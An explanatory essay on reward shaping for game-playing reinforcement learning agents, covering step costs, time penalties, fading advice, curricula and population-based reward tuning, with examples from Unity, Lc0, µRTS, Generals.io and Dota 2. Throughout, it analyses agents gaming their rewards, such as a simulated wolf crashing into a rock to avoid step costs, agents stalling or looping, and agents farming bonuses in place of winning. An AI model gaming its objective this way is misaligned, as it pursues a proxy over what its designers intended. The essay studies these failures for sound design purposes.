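In a widely shared story from the Chinese web, a simulated wolf killed itself to avoid a step cost. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a newsletter issue summarising a translated Chinese article, reports that the wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock, and lost 0.1 for each second before it caught a sheep. After 20,000 rounds of training, it had become worse at catching sheep and was running into the rock instead.

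A poor hunter did better by crashing into the rock immediately. A failed 30-second chase loses 3 points, while an immediate crash loses 1. If the chase succeeds with probability *p*, its expected return is 10*p* − 3, which is better than crashing only when *p* is above 20%.

A hunter good enough to be certain of catching a sheep should chase it rather than crash into the rock, as long as the chase takes less than 110 seconds. Crashing may therefore have been a local optimum for beginners rather than the best policy under the reward, much as waiting was for beginners in the fencing game.

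People on social media compared the wolf to young workers who had given up on promotion, and some blamed the designers' choice of rewards. But according to ChinAI, one of the designers, known as Sdust, said in a video that the main problem was too little training, and the wolf did eventually learn to catch the sheep. The account is second-hand and gives no success rates, but Sdust's explanation fits the published rewards. The step cost made early learning harder by penalizing failed chases, even though successful hunting still earned the most reward.

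### A fighting game with and without a step cost

*Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI* (Halina and Guzdial, 2022) reports a case in which a step cost seemed necessary. Halina and Guzdial trained agents for FightingICE, a fighting game made for research, to be opponents of similar strength with different styles. Three agents had hand-written rewards, meant to make one aggressive, one balanced and one counter-attacking. Each agent gained 1,000 points for a win and 100 for certain hits, and lost 1,000 points for a defeat and 1 for every step. The balanced agent also lost 50 points when the opponent hit it.

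Halina and Guzdial used a step cost to keep the agents from stalling or repeating the same actions in a loop, and found it necessary for reasonable behaviour. With a step cost, any loop that earns no reward loses points, but at 1 point per step, a loop that landed a rewarded hit every 50 steps would still earn 50 points each time round.

Halina and Guzdial used no step cost in their main method because they didn't want to rule out strategies that win when time runs out. The method first rewarded three agents for choosing different actions from one another, then trained each on wins and losses alone. The agents could see how much time remained, so they could learn when to play for a timeout.

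These three agents won 60 of their 90 matches against the agents with hand-written rewards. Besides having no step cost, they had no rewards for hits and had gone through an extra stage of training, so we can't tell whether removing the step cost made them stronger. All the agents trained against an opponent that moved at random, so the experiment is also weak evidence about self-play. Two of the agents trained without a step cost drew five of their ten matches against each other, and these were the only draws in the tournament. Halina and Guzdial do not say whether those matches ran out of time.

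The step cost was small compared with the reward for winning, but it could add up. If we ignore discounting and the rewards for hits, an agent with 400 steps left and less than a 20% chance of winning would do better to lose immediately.

### Hurrying the winner without rewarding a slow loss

A designer can avoid encouraging agents to lose slowly or on purpose by reducing only the reward for winning as time passes. Unity, a company that makes software for building games, does this in a two-against-two soccer game it provides for training agents. According to Unity's *Example Learning Environments*, a team that scores gets 1 minus a time penalty, which grows by 1/*N* per step, where *N* is the maximum number of steps. A team that concedes gets −1 regardless of when the goal is scored. A goal halfway through the time limit is therefore worth 0.5 to the scoring team and −1 to the other.

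The Unity engineer andrewcoh (2020) explained the choice in a code review, saying that penalizing a team for every step regardless of the result would give it a reason to lose faster, whereas penalizing only the winner gives it a reason to win faster. The engineer also thought the trained agents defended much more stably and credited the new reward. This is weak evidence for the reward's effect, because the same changes included new training settings and a curriculum to speed up learning.

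Unity's reward still leaves some reasons to stall. If neither team scores, neither gets a reward, so a team that is about to concede gains 1 by holding out until time runs out. The incentive to attack also weakens during the game because a goal is worth less and less, while conceding always costs 1. Suppose a team can either play safely for a goalless draw or try an attack that wins with probability *p* and otherwise concedes. If a fraction *f* of the time has passed, attacking is better when

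*p* > 1/(2 − *f*).

The threshold is 50% at the start, 67% at half-time and 91% with a tenth of the time left. A reward meant to hurry the agents can therefore make them cautious near the end. If the value of a win fell only from 1 to 0.9, the threshold would never rise above 53%, but the agents would also have less reason to hurry.

The calculation ignores discounting. If the agent trains with γ below 1, a later loss again costs less than an earlier one. To cancel this effect, the designer can combine discounting with a step cost of exactly 1 − γ. A player who loses after *T* steps then gets

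−γᵀ − (1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = −γᵀ − (1 − γᵀ) = −1,

however long the game lasts. At γ = 0.99, this step cost is 0.01. With a smaller one, the loser gains by delay, and with a larger one, it gains by losing quickly. (In Blade & Soul, where a loss cost 10 points, the balance point was 0.05 and the largest time penalty was 0.008.)

Discounting gives the same incentives without a step cost if a win scores 2, a draw 1 and a loss 0. Every return is then 1 higher than with the step cost, so the ranking of policies does not change. A player who is sure to lose gains nothing by delaying, and a player with any chance of winning does better to play on than to lose on purpose.

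This scoring can still encourage bad attacks, because a distant draw is worth little. At γ = 0.99, a safe draw 100 steps away is worth 0.37. An immediate attack that wins one time in five and otherwise loses is worth 0.4, so the discounted score favors attacking. If the game's real rules score a draw halfway between a win and a loss, holding the draw is much better.

Another option is to penalize each step only for the side that is supposed to attack. In Unity's game of two strikers against a goalkeeper, each striker loses 0.001 per step and the goalkeeper gains 0.001. The strikers get 1 for scoring and the goalkeeper loses 1 for conceding. Rewarding the goalkeeper for prolonging the game is reasonable here because its task is to keep the ball out for as long as possible. In a game where both sides have to attack, the same reward would encourage stalling.

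### Using speed to choose between winning moves

The designer can also leave the reward alone and take speed into account only when the agent chooses a move. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source chess program that learns through self-play, does this. A program that chooses moves only by its chance of winning doesn't favor a quick checkmate over a slow one, so in a won position it may move its pieces back and forth, which chess players call shuffling.

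In 2020, Lc0's developers added support for an estimate of how many moves remain in the game. They hoped the program could use it to look for shorter wins during play, and that a preference for shorter wins during training could give the network games with less shuffling to learn from. The announcement reports no results for either use (Lc0, 2020).

An ideal tie-break would compare speed only when two moves have the same chance of winning, so it would never give up winning chances. But the program works with estimates, which are rarely exactly equal. If one move has an estimated winning chance of 98.1% and another 98.0%, a strict tie-break always picks the first, even if winning that way takes fifty moves longer and the difference is only noise.

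Lc0 therefore lets speed outweigh small differences in expected result. It scores each position with a number Q, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. According to Lc0's *Engine parameters*, the program adjusts for game length only when Q is above 0.80 or below −0.80. Without draws, a Q of 0.80 would mean a 90% chance of winning. The adjustment is at most 0.03 by default, or 1.5 percentage points of winning chance.

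Lc0's listed settings for one tournament final include an adjustment of 0.0027 for each move by which a choice shortens or lengthens the game. Before other scaling, this adjustment reaches its maximum at a difference of about eleven moves. Discounting at γ = 0.99 would make an immediate win worth about 0.10 more than a win eleven moves later, and the difference would keep growing with longer delays.

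The limit prevents the tradeoff between the quick and careful plans that discounting allowed. Without draws, a 70% chance of winning gives a Q of 0.4 and a 90% chance gives 0.8, and an adjustment of 0.03 cannot make up that gap. The threshold is a further safeguard, because speed stops counting if a series of slightly risky choices brings Q below 0.80. Lc0 (2023) recommends raising the threshold to 0.9 or 0.95 for some experimental settings.

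The adjustment also makes Lc0 prefer moves that lengthen the game when it is losing, just as discounting would. This can be good play in chess, because a longer game gives the opponent more chances to make a mistake. But if two copies of Lc0 played each other, the winning copy would try to shorten the game while the losing copy tried to lengthen it, and the length of the game would again depend on which one controlled the pace.

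Another Lc0 setting comes closer to an ideal tie-break. It uses tables of solved endgames to identify winning moves, and considers only those that lead soonest to a capture or a pawn move, either of which resets chess's fifty-move count. This doesn't reduce the chance of winning, because every move it considers is a proven win. The route to checkmate is not always the shortest, and the tables cover only positions with few pieces left. The setting is off by default.

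## Can an agent be helped to learn and still be trained only to win?

Lc0's preference for quick wins doesn't change the training reward, but it only helps a program that can already win. An agent that almost never wins needs help much earlier in training. Bansal and colleagues gave their wrestling agents a bonus for basic movement and gradually reduced it to zero, so that by the end of training the agents were rewarded only for the result. Designers can also give the bonuses to a second agent, start games close to a win, or adjust the size of each bonus according to which agents win.

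### Advice that fades

When a bonus fades, the agent's value estimates still include bonuses it will no longer receive, and it has to unlearn them. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) presents a method called policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which avoids this by keeping the bonuses out of the reward and letting them influence only which move the agent picks.

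The agent keeps two tables. Q(*s*, *a*) holds its estimates of the return from the real reward, and A(*s*, *a*) holds its estimates of the bonuses it would collect from that move onwards. Except when exploring, it picks the move with the highest value of

Q(*s*, *a*) + ξA(*s*, *a*),

where ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/*C* after each game. After *C* games, the bonuses have no influence.

Suppose a beginner at fencing values waiting at 0 and a lunge at −0.25, and the designer's advice adds 0.5 more to lunging than to waiting. The beginner lunges at first, because −0.25 + 0.5 is above 0, and so practises recovering. With *C* = 100, the advice no longer outweighs the −0.25 after 50 games. If the fencer can by then recover more than two times in three, lunging is worthwhile without the advice and the fencer keeps doing it. Otherwise, it goes back to waiting.

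Behboudian and colleagues first tested PIES on a grid of four squares, with deliberately bad advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. The agent still learned the shortest route, but an agent trained with an earlier method, which turns the advice into a changing potential, did not. With good advice, an agent using PIES learned faster than an unaided agent, both on a 20-by-20 grid and at balancing a pole on a cart.

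Of the four values of *C* tried on the small grid, the lowest, 5, worked best with bad advice, and the highest, 50, worked best with good advice. In theory, the agent finds the best policy with any *C* as long as it keeps exploring, but a designer who doesn't know how good the advice is may have to try several values. All these tests involved a single agent in a small task.

### A helper that earns the bonuses

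PIES needs an estimate for every possible move, whereas many self-play agents learn a policy directly. Huang and Ontañón's action guidance works with such agents. It trains a main agent, whose reward is the real objective, and a helper, whose reward includes the designer's bonuses, on the same games. At each step, the helper picks the move with probability ε, and otherwise the main agent does.

Both agents learn from every move, so the algorithm has to correct for which agent picked it. It weights each move by the probability that the learning agent would have made it, divided by the probability under the policy that picked it. If the helper attacks half the time in some position and the main agent would attack a tenth of the time, the helper's attack gets a weight of 0.2 in the main agent's training. An exact correction would multiply these weights over the whole game, which would make the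 estimates very erratic. Huang and Ontañón therefore weight each move separately and limit how far one update can change a policy.

The value of ε determines how quickly the main agent takes over. It stays at 0.95 during what Huang and Ontañón call the shift period, so the helper picks 19 moves out of 20. During the adaptation period that follows, ε falls in a straight line. They compared three schedules:

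- In the slow hand-over, the shift lasts 2 million steps and the adaptation 7 million. The helper still picks half the moves 5.3 million steps into training.
- In the quick hand-over, the shift lasts 800,000 steps and the adaptation 1 million.
- In the partial hand-over, each period lasts 2 million steps, but ε stops at 0.5, so the helper goes on picking half the moves.

The hardest of the three tasks was a full game of µRTS against an opponent that chose its moves at random but favored attacking and gathering resources. The main agent got a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The helper got 5 for a win and 7 for each combat unit it produced, so a single combat unit earned more than a win. It also got 1 for each new worker, each resource harvested, each resource brought home and each valid attack, 0.2 for each building, and a small reward for moving closer to the enemy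 base.

Huang and Ontañón show a typical game from each kind of agent. The agent trained on the helper's reward alone built workers, barracks and combat units and attacked the enemy, but it had not won by step 6,000. The guided agent usually learned to attack early with its workers. In the game shown, it was about to win at step 440.

Training used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, which gave the guided agent a reason to win early. The shaped agent, however, stopped receiving bonuses once it won. With discounting, the bonuses from one valid attack every 20 moves add up to about 5.5 if the attacks continue long enough, slightly more than the value of an immediate win.

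### What the hand-over changed

The table gives average scores over ten training runs, measured by the main agent's reward. The attack task counts valid attacks, the building task counts combat units, and the score for the full game is the share of games won minus the share lost. Some versions of the program also skipped any update whose batch of games contained no reward.

| Training method | Attack task | Building task | Full game |
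|---|---|---|---|
| Real objective only | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward only | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Slow hand-over | 11.00 | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Slow hand-over, skipping | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |
| Quick hand-over | 11.00 | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Quick hand-over, skipping | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.05 |
| Partial hand-over | 11.00 | 9.67 | 0.40 |
| Partial hand-over, skipping | 10.67 | 9.36 | 0.30 |

Agents trained only on the real objective learned nothing useful in the building task or the full game. In the full game, the best guided agents averaged 0.52 against a nearly random opponent, much better than the shaped agents but still far from winning every time. Their results varied widely between runs, with a spread of 0.35. Without skipping, the slow hand-over scored only 0.11, about the same as shaping. But skipping lowered the slow hand-over's score in the building task, and Huang and Ontañón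 call the evidence on it inconclusive.

The quick hand-over failed in the full game, apparently because the main agent stopped getting help before it had learned to win. The slow hand-over showed a different fault in the building task. Shaped agents harvested every resource before producing any combat units, which would leave them defenceless against an early attack. Agents with the quick hand-over and skipping dropped this habit and had three combat units by step 890, compared with step 1,410 for the shaped agents. Agents with the slow hand-over and skipping kept the habit, even though their own reward was only for combat units. The table doesn't show this difference because the score counts units regardless of when they appear.

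The partial hand-over did fairly well in all three tasks. But the helper still picks half of that player's moves, so the player is only partly trained to win.

The experiments did not use self-play. In self-play, helpers would pick most of the early moves on both sides, and they could settle into a truce in which both players farm and neither wins. The main agent would then have no wins or losses to learn from.

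### Starting close to the win

Easier starting positions make wins more common without any bonus. Straka and colleagues used them to train their 2026 Generals.io agent on wins and losses alone. The two bases were 2–6 steps apart at first, then 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28.

The agent moved to the next range when it won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random. Passing this easy test shows that the agent can find and capture a base at that distance, but it doesn't show that the agent plays well. The agent must learn most of what it knows about good play through self-play in the last range, which has the same distances as the real game.

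The bases are closer for both players, so neither side starts with an advantage. If training instead began with one player a move from victory, that player would nearly always win, and the result would give little information about how well either side played.

A curriculum like this can still teach bad habits. When the bases are three steps apart, an immediate attack may be the best plan, but over 20 steps it may leave the attacker's own base exposed. The agent has to unlearn the early attack as the distance grows, though the reward no longer favours it. The designer must also be able to start the game from any position and have some idea of which positions are easy.

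Even with the curriculum, an agent can be slow to start learning. In one of Straka and colleagues' tests, two of five runs with the same settings stayed on an early plateau before improving, one for about 16 hours and the other for about 20.

### Two agents for Generals.io

A year earlier, Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, trained an agent for the same game with potential-based shaping. The potential rose when the agent had more land, soldiers or castles than its opponent. This agent won 71.9% of its games against a version trained without shaping. The unshaped version was overly aggressive, and experienced human players could also fend off its attacks.

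The advantage was smaller against a third agent, which only imitated human players. The shaped agent won 73.6% of games against the imitator, and the unshaped agent won 68.8%. This suggests the shaped agent was especially good at exploiting the unshaped agent's reckless attacks.

| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | imitation of 16,320 human games | random play |
| Training reward | result plus potential-based shaping | result alone |
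| Opponents in self-play | its three most recent predecessors | its current self |
| Length of self-play training | 36 hours on one GPU | 7 days on four GPUs |
| Place on the public ladder | top 25 | first in ten weekly standings in a row |

The 2026 agent beat the 2025 agent 22–1, and its one loss was due to a connection failure. It also won 189 of 256 games against the player whom the Generals.io community considers the best ever. Training on wins and losses therefore does not inevitably produce the weakness that the 2025 agent showed without shaping.

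The 22–1 score does not show that shaping held the older agent back, because the 2026 agent had a different kind of network and far more training. It trained on about 40 billion turns. At the 3,500 turns per second reported for the older simulator, 36 hours would produce about 450 million turns.

Straka and colleagues tested the effect of shaping separately by training eight agents on a smaller board, four with shaping and four without. All eight used the starting-distance curriculum. The potential was

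Φ = 0.3 × ln(*a*/*a′*)/ln 1.6 + 0.3 × ln(*l*/*l′*)/ln 1.3,

where *a* and *l* are the agent's soldiers and land, and *a′* and *l′* are the opponent's. Each fraction stays between −1 and 1, so an army more than 60% larger than the opponent's earns nothing extra. A 20% larger army is worth about 0.12, compared with 1 for winning. The potential was 0 at the end of the game and training used γ = 1, so this shaping met the conditions under which the best play stays the same.

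The shaped agents were slightly behind at first, then won 75% of direct games after 24 hours and 65% after 48. By then, their average lead had fallen from 150 Elo points to 90. In two of the four matched pairs the agents were level, and in the other two the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219 points.

This fits the description of potential-based shaping as a head start. Shaping would probably help a designer with one GPU and two days, but a designer with four GPUs and a week can evidently do without it. Straka and colleagues expect the lead to shrink further with more training, but they did not train a shaped agent for as long as their final agent. With that much training, a shaped agent might have become just as strong sooner or ended up stronger.

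### How far results alone can take an agent

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the designers of OpenAI Five trained an agent with rewards only for the game's outcome, and that it reached a rating of 155 on TrueSkill, a scale similar to Elo. On the version of the scale used in the paper, random play is rated 0, and an agent rated 8.3 points above its opponent wins about 80% of games. A scripted opponent was rated about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions was rated 254. The outcome-only run was a small experiment, so 155 is not the limit of what such training can achieve.

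The designers gave that run a one-hour discount horizon. They also lengthened the main agent's horizon from one minute to 14 during training. With a 14-minute horizon, the reward for a win 45 minutes away keeps about 4% of its value. A skilled agent became stronger when they continued training it with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes.

Ataraxos, the Stratego agent, shows that outcome rewards can be enough in a game with much hidden information. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* reports that it started from random play and learned from the results of 163 million games against itself. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, it won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Training took a week on 16 GPUs and cost a few thousand dollars, about one five-hundredth as much as the earlier agent DeepNash. Ataraxos also searches ahead before each move,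 so its match results do not come from the trained policy alone.

The training did include help that faded. A penalty initially kept the policy for moving pieces close to random play, and the designers gradually reduced it. The agent remained weak if they reduced the penalty too slowly. If they did so too quickly, it improved fast at first, but its play became so predictable that it had little capacity left to learn and was often easy to exploit. Designers must therefore still choose a schedule for this kind of help, even when the reward includes no bonuses for good play.

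Both Ataraxos and the 2026 Generals.io agent depended on very fast simulators. Ataraxos's Stratego simulator aimed for about 10 million board updates per second, whereas OpenAI Five's training games ran at about half the speed of a normal Dota 2 game. When games run slowly or need a lot of compute, it may be impractical to wait for an agent trained without shaping to catch up with one trained with it.

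### Tuning the bonuses by win rate

Another approach keeps the bonuses throughout training but adjusts their size according to match results. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) applied it to capture the flag, a team game in which players carry the enemy's flag back to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The game also gives players points for events such as picking up a flag or hitting an opponent.

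Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents together. Each had its own set of weights *w*, which turned 13 kinds of event into rewards. Training worked at two levels:

- In the inner loop, each agent learned by reinforcement learning to maximise its own weighted and discounted rewards.
- In the outer loop, the program looked for weights that led to a higher probability of winning. It replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones, changing the weights and other training settings slightly.

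An agent trained only on the final result learned nothing. The best agent with hand-chosen rewards improved but levelled off below strong human players, while the agents with tuned rewards surpassed those players. Two professional game testers practised for twelve hours against a fixed pair of the tuned agents and won only 25% of games. The tuned agents also had a network designed to plan over longer periods and trained against a varied population, so their success may not be due to reward tuning alone.

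The reward weights changed as the agents improved. The weight on picking up the enemy flag started large and later shrank. The reward for hitting opponents and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled, and the agents spent more time defending their base. With fixed weights, a designer would have had to choose one compromise for both early and late training.

This method can remove a bonus that encourages farming, but only if some agents already win without farming. In the earlier example of a player one move from victory, any bonus above about 0.0101 makes farming better than finishing when γ = 0.99. An agent with a bonus of 0.02 farms, while one with a bonus of 0.005 wins, so the outer loop copies the smaller bonus. But if all 30 agents start with bonuses above 0.0101, every game could end without a winner. The outer loop in Jaderberg and colleagues' system breaks ties at random, so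 it would select agents at random until a random change lowered one of the bonuses below the threshold.

Win rates are also noisy. After 2,500 games between equal agents, the measured win rate still has a standard error of one percentage point, so small improvements in the weights are hard to detect. Jaderberg and colleagues list two further limitations. The population tends to lose its variety, and the selection is greedy. It favours whatever wins now and could discard weights that would have led to better play after more training.

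The agents still maximise the weighted rewards, and only the outer loop maximises wins. If no available choice of weights gives the highest reward to the policy that wins most, tuning the weights cannot fix the reward.

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) report that a few simple rewards can be enough for simulated soccer players to begin to cooperate. They tuned these rewards automatically, and none directly encouraged cooperation. The players first moved at random, then chased the ball, and eventually showed signs of teamwork.

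Adding rewards for teamwork made a later system worse. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), players with extra rewards for coordination moved and controlled the ball about as well as players without them. But the ball travelled towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly on average, which suggests they shot less. The paper suggests that conflicting rewards were hard to balance and that a population of only 16 agents may have been too small to tune so many weights. Each added bonus gives the outer loop another weight to set from the same noisy results.
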